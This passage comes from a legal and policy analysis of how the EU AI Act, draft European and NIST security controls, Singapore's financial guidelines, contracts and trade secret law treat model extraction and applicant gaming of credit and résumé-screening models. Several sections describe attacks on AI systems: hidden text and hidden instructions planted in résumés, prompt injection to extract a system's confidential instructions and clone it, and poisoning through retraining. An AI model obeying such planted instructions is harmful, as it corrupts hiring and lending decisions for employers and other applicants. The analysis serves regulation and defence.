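Extraction fits the list better than it fits the general duty. Someone who recovers the loan formula with four queries violates the model's confidentiality but doesn't alter the system's "use, outputs or performance". Recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports a wider reading of the duty that would cover extraction, because it also mentions attempts to compromise a system's "security properties". Recitals aren't binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret unclear provisions, so a provider would be unwise to assume it can ignore extraction.

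How much it must do is less clear. The words "where appropriate" allow a vendor to argue that no technical measure can keep a four-number formula secret from business customers who need its probabilities. That argument would be convincing for the loan formula, but much less so for a large ensemble whose vendor has never measured how many queries it takes to copy it.

### Whether an applicant is an "unauthorised third party"

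No court has decided whether ordinary gaming counts as an attack under Article 15(5), and the text supports arguments on both sides. A ruling is unlikely soon because the duty doesn't apply yet.

A loan applicant is a third party in the ordinary sense, since she is neither the provider nor the deployer. Permission to apply for a loan arguably doesn't include permission to manipulate the model used to assess the application. A model that relies on a single day's debt ratio also has a weakness that an applicant can exploit.

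On the other hand, the lender invites the applicant to submit her figures, so it is odd to call her unauthorised when she does. Recital 76 refers to "malicious" third parties, which hardly describes someone who borrows money from her brother for a month. One of the Act's aims is also to protect people assessed by high-risk systems, and treating applicants as attackers for responding sensibly to a published rule would turn the Act against them.

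The second set of arguments seems stronger when the submitted figures are true. It weakens as the applicant's conduct gets closer to tampering with the software:

| What the applicant does | Does Article 15(5) apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pays off a credit card for good | No | She has become a safer borrower |
| Clears the card for a month with her brother's money | Probably not | The recorded figure is true and the lender asked for it |
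| Claims an income of $58,000 instead of $40,000 | Unclear | She commits fraud, but a lie may not exploit a flaw in the system |
| Hides keywords in a résumé | Arguable | The software reads text that a recruiter can't see |
| Hides instructions to the model in a résumé | Probably | She takes control of how the software behaves |

Punzi and colleagues list "white-fonting attacks", meaning hidden text in résumés, under Article 15(5), and so treat at least some applicants as attackers. Their view carries no legal weight, but it suggests how recruitment software developers may read the provision.

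Even if Article 15(5) does not require a provider to resist ordinary gaming, other provisions may require it to deal with the consequences. Gaming by applicants makes a credit model less accurate, and the provider has to keep accuracy at an appropriate level. Article 15(4) requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those from interaction with people. For systems that keep learning after release, it also requires measures against feedback loops, which could arise if a lender automatically retrains its model on loans to applicants whose gaming went undetected.

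*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, points to the Act's risk management rules as a further safeguard, since they require providers to evaluate reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines this as use contrary to the system's purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A loan officer who retypes a customer's debts until the model approves the loan is clearly using the model, though an applicant who fills in a form may not be. After the European bank's experience, a provider would find it hard to argue that such misuse by loan officers was unforeseeable.

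### The draft European standard

Article 15 doesn't specify how to test a model or how much resistance is enough. European standards bodies are trying to supply these details in prEN 18282, a draft standard on cybersecurity for AI systems. According to DIN, the German standards body, the draft came out on 15 May 2026 and the public could comment until 15 July.

The draft starts with the circumstances in which a system operates, then covers its vulnerabilities, the threats against it, the resulting risks, the choice of measures, testing and documentation. The vendor of the loan formula would first record who can query it and what they see. It would then list exact probabilities as a vulnerability and a customer who wants to stop paying as a threat, and estimate how much damage a copy would do. It could then restrict the probabilities or use another measure, test the result and document its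 reasons.

The Act leaves open what counts as a confidentiality attack. The draft defines the term to include model extraction and attempts to infer "proprietary system behaviour" from a system's outputs. The second category is broad enough to cover a broker who probes for the lender's approval threshold without copying the whole model.

Its definitions fit gaming less well. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that causes a significantly different and unwanted result, such as a picture with added noise. An application that hides 11 points of the applicant's debt ratio might meet that definition, depending on what counts as small. Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in data that an AI system later processes, which describes a résumé with a hidden command. But most of the hidden text in the hireEZ résumés was professional content, such as lists of skills,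 rather than instructions.

The draft standard's testing clauses resemble the validation methods described earlier. They cover adversarial and confidentiality tests, red-team exercises, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. A provider can substitute other measures when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, if it justifies the choice in its documentation. This is sensible, but it also gives providers an excuse to skip tests they would rather not pay for, so the standard's value will depend on how critically authorities read those justifications.

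Following a standard of this kind is voluntary. But if the Commission accepts the final version, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Following the draft does not create this presumption.

### Later deadlines

The Act's rules apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, including those used in credit, insurance and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Jugel's presentation gives the original dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, which were postponed by the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026.

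The delay gives the standards bodies time to finish their work and providers time to test their systems. However, an applicant rejected by a badly defended model in 2026 or most of 2027 can't rely on Article 15. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally come under them only after a significant change in design, so a lender that keeps using an old credit model without such a change could avoid them for longer.

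### NIST's controls for a résumé screener

NIST, which published Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks, also maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. Federal agencies must use the catalogue, and many companies use it voluntarily. An overlay adapts it to a particular kind of system. In a draft outline from January, NIST (2026) proposes an overlay for predictive AI and gives two examples. One is software that reads résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the first round of screening. The employer then updates the model with the results of interviews and hires.

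The outline links each control to code numbers from the taxonomy. Three of them matter most here:

| Control | What the employer would do | Attacks linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-06) | Give each person, program and AI agent only the access it needs, with separate accounts for training and screening | Data poisoning and model poisoning |
| Prevent exfiltration (SC-07(10)) | Stop information about the model or its training data from leaking out through normal use | Model extraction, and three ways of learning about the training data |
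| Automated real-time monitoring (SI-04(02)) | Track activity around the model and alert staff when it falls outside set limits | Model extraction |

The three attacks on training data are reconstructing records, finding out whether a particular person's record was included, and inferring facts about the data as a whole.

These links show what NIST considers each control's main purpose, but they are incomplete. Least privilege, for example, also limits extraction, because a stolen login then reveals less. The description of real-time monitoring mentions poisoning and evasion, but its code refers only to extraction.

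Evasion, the attack closest to gaming, appears mainly under controls that employers apply before they use a model or when they change it. One control is a set of quality metrics, which can include resistance to known attacks. Employers are expected not to deploy a model that fails these metrics. An employer could use them to set a limit on how often hidden text may raise a candidate's rating.

None of the example controls mentions candidates who hide text. The closest one checks incoming data for system commands, as websites check for malicious database queries. It might catch a command to the operating system, but a hidden list of programming languages would pass. NIST also proposes to include a control that restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. Restricting sources can't work for résumés, because candidates write them, but restricting formats could work if the employer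 accepted only plain text or converted each file to what a person would see.

The employer in NIST's example retrains the model on interviews and hires, so a candidate who games the model can also poison its next version. Least privilege does not prevent this, because the candidate doesn't need access to the training system.

NIST planned to publish a full draft for comment by the end of June 2026 and to finish the whole series in 2027. When NIST updated the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October, the page still listed the January outline as the latest text on predictive AI. NIST renamed the project that day because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project's scope is unchanged and still includes ordinary résumé screeners.

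### Singapore's guidelines

On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). They are broader than SR 26-2, which leaves out generative and agentic AI. The four-number loan formula could still fall outside the guidelines if a lender argued that a simple statistical formula isn't AI.

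The Monetary Authority of Singapore expects financial institutions to manage riskier uses of AI more strictly. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting need closer scrutiny and stronger controls. Each institution must also keep an inventory of its AI systems, with their approved uses and the people accountable for them.

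According to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026), an institution remains accountable for AI that another company builds or runs. It should get enough assurance from the supplier to judge whether the system suits its purpose, and add its own controls where that assurance falls short. If it still can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

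This addresses the gap Article 15 leaves between vendor and deployer. A Singaporean lender that rents a credit score can't blame the vendor if applicants game the score by hiding debts the lender never checked. The lender also has a reason to ask the vendor how easily outsiders can copy the score, although it has little bargaining power if only one or two vendors supply the market.

The guidelines take effect in two stages. From 7 October 2027, boards and senior managers must have clear responsibility for AI risk, and institutions need their inventories and risk assessments. The expectations on cybersecurity, testing, human oversight and third-party AI follow a year later. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence risk management* and the other reports give 7 October 2028 for this second stage, but The Straits Times gives 8 October. Lenders will therefore have to list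 their credit models a year before MAS expects them to have tested the models under these guidelines.

Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* described the November 2025 draft as a set of high-level supervisory expectations. MAS guidelines aren't law, and departing from them isn't an offence, but MAS can consider poor compliance when it assesses how risky an institution is. That gives MAS more influence over a bank it supervises continuously than over a software vendor it doesn't supervise.

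### Voluntary and academic frameworks

Financial firms have also written their own guidance. The *AI Governance Framework* (2026) from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the industry, catalogues risks and countermeasures, with references to the AI Act, NIST's publications and other rules. Its third version appeared on 26 October.

The framework covers several threats to decision models that use language models. Hidden instructions in a document could bias a loan decision or a fraud check. Attackers could use prompt injection to extract a system's confidential instructions and build a clone. Fraudsters could gradually feed false information to a system that keeps learning. Even without an attacker, a language model could invent a past bankruptcy when summarising a loan application.

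Because the framework concentrates on generative AI, it treats cloning mainly as a result of prompt injection. But someone can copy the loan formula without prompt injection, by asking four ordinary questions and solving four equations. A bank that used only this framework could protect its chatbot and still leave its credit score open to copying.

In *SoK: Machine Learning Governance*, Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that developers need ways to establish who owns a model before anyone can hold the right party responsible for it. Accountability then depends on tracing failures to their source and auditing the system, while assurance depends on testing whether it meets its security requirements. The owner should also be able to repair or retire the model throughout its life.

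One ownership technique they discuss is proof-of-learning, in which a developer saves intermediate versions of a model during training. Anyone who later disputes ownership can be asked for the same record, which a copier shouldn't have. Other researchers have since found ways to forge such records. The technique doesn't help with the loan formula, because a copier could fit a similar formula to her own data in seconds and save every step.

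Under the approach Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson call model access governance, companies, governments and evaluators would base decisions about access on evidence of what each kind of access makes possible. They argue that too little of this evidence exists. A fidelity curve is one example, and shows a lender what a broker could do with 1,000 queries. A similar curve for auditors, showing how many unfair decisions they find with each level of access, would help a regulator see how many they would miss if access were refused. Their proposal is the only one of these frameworks built around the conflict between protecting a model and letting others examine it, but nobody has to follow it.

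### Contracts after copying

A vendor's most direct remedy against a business customer is a contract. The vendor can forbid customers to train a substitute model on its scores, except in approved validation tests. It can also reserve the right to inspect their systems and require them to delete any copy.

Suppose the vendor of the loan formula charges $0.50 per score, and the smaller lender submits 10,000 applications every four weeks. The lender could copy the formula with four queries, for $2, and stop paying the vendor $65,000 a year. If the vendor sued for breach of contract, it could ask for its lost fees and a court order against further use. The two companies could also agree on the damages in advance, so that the vendor would not have to calculate its loss. Courts may refuse to enforce the agreed sum if it is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss.

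A contract binds only the parties to it. If the smaller lender passes the formula to a broker, the vendor can sue the lender but may have no contract claim against the broker. A fraudster with 30 SIM cards may have accepted the lender's terms under a false name each time, but those terms are of little use to the lender if nobody can find him.

It is also difficult to prove that a customer trained a copy, because neither query logs nor fingerprints are reliable evidence of it. A contractual right to inspect the customer's training data and code is probably more useful than either.

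A lender could put a clause in its application form that forbids applicants from using its decisions to learn how the model works. But the law may entitle applicants to the reasons for a refusal, and those reasons are meant to be acted on.

### Trade secrets and *Compulife v. Newman*

Trade secret law can apply even without a contract. In the United States, information qualifies if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The owner must show that somebody acquired, used or disclosed it wrongfully. A court can order the copier to stop and award the owner damages based on its losses and the copier's gains, plus up to twice that amount for wilful and malicious conduct.

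The main obstacle is that US law allows reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it) and discovering the same information independently. Extraction looks a lot like reverse engineering, since the copier studies the service's answers. A rival lender can also plausibly say that it trained a similar model on its own loans.

*Compulife v. Newman* shows when the way data is copied can overcome this obstacle. Compulife, a small software company, compiled life insurance premiums into a database and sold access to insurance agents. It also ran a free website where anyone could get quotes by entering details such as age and health. The defendants ran competing websites. A hacker working for them used a program to request quotes for every combination of personal details in two postal areas, and collected more than 43 million quotes. Compulife also accused the defendants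 of getting its licensed software under false pretences.

The trial judge first found for the defendants, partly because the quotes were available to the public. In 2020, the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit rejected that reasoning. It said a database can be a trade secret even when each quote in it is public, if nobody could realistically collect the whole database by hand. Compulife had invited people to take as many quotes as a human being could, but a program could take far more. A person collecting one quote a minute, day and night, would need about 82 years to collect 43 million. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court, which found that the defendants had misappropriated the trade secret. The appeals court upheld that finding in 2024.

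Under this ruling, the law may protect a model least when it is easiest to copy. The ruling helps owners whose models take many queries to copy, such as the small neural network that returned only decisions. Copying it took 108,200 queries, which would be difficult to make by hand. The owner of a simple model gets much less help. Four loan applications are enough to copy the loan formula perfectly, and a person can type them into a form in ten minutes, so the argument about superhuman volume fails.

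Compulife's case also differs from extraction because the defendants took the quotes themselves and used them to answer their own customers. A surrogate contains only patterns inferred from the original's answers, so a court could see building one as closer to ordinary reverse engineering. The finding also depended on the facts, including the conduct of the people involved, so it doesn't make all automated querying unlawful.

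The contract matters more under European law. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive allows a person to study and test a product that is on public sale, or one that she lawfully holds if no valid duty restricts her from doing so. A clause against reverse engineering can therefore make a customer's otherwise lawful testing an unlawful way to acquire a trade secret. In the United States, it is less certain that breaking such a clause also violates trade secret law.

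A vendor that returns exact probabilities to every free trial account, sets no quota and keeps no logs will struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to keep its model's formula secret. Ordinary defences such as rounding and identity checks may be worth having to support that claim, even when a determined copier could get past them.

The argument about volume could also apply to auditors, such as a journalist who sends 50,000 automated test applications to look for discrimination. The EU directive protects people who acquire or reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. The equivalent American protection is narrower and mainly covers confidential reports to officials or lawyers about suspected violations of law. A researcher in the United States therefore has good reason to get permission first, though a company is less likely to give it if it has a lot to hide.

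### How the rules compare

| Rule or framework | Who is bound | Extraction named? | Gaming named? | Evidence required | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only as "confidentiality attacks" | No, though evasion is | Technical documentation and the provider's declaration | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
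| prEN 18282 (draft) | Nobody | Yes | No, though prompt injection is | Risk analysis, attack tests and reasons for the measures chosen | Nothing |
| NIST overlay (draft) | Nobody yet | Yes, through attack codes | No, though evasion is | Records that the controls are in place | Nothing yet |
| SR 26-2 | US banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets, as guidance | No | No | Validation suited to the model's risk | No penalty for the departure alone |
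| Singapore guidelines | All financial institutions there, as guidance, from October 2027 | General duties on cybersecurity | General duties on testing | Inventory, risk assessment and, from 2028, testing | Possible effect on MAS's view of the institution |
| FINOS framework | Nobody | Yes, as cloning through prompt injection | Partly, as prompt injection and poisoning | None | Nothing |
| Academic governance proposals | Nobody | Yes, as a question of ownership or access | No | Proof of ownership, audits or evidence about access | Nothing |
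| Contract | The parties | If the vendor writes it in | If the parties write it in | Proof of the breach and the loss | Damages or a court order |
| Trade secret law | Anyone who takes the secret wrongfully | Not by name, but it can apply | No | Proof of secrecy, value and wrongful conduct | Damages or a court order |

The two remedies for copying apply only after someone has a copy, and a court order can't erase four numbers that a broker has memorized. The law gives the owner even less protection against gaming. An applicant who lies may be prosecuted for fraud, but hiding a debt for a month while reporting true figures is usually legal.
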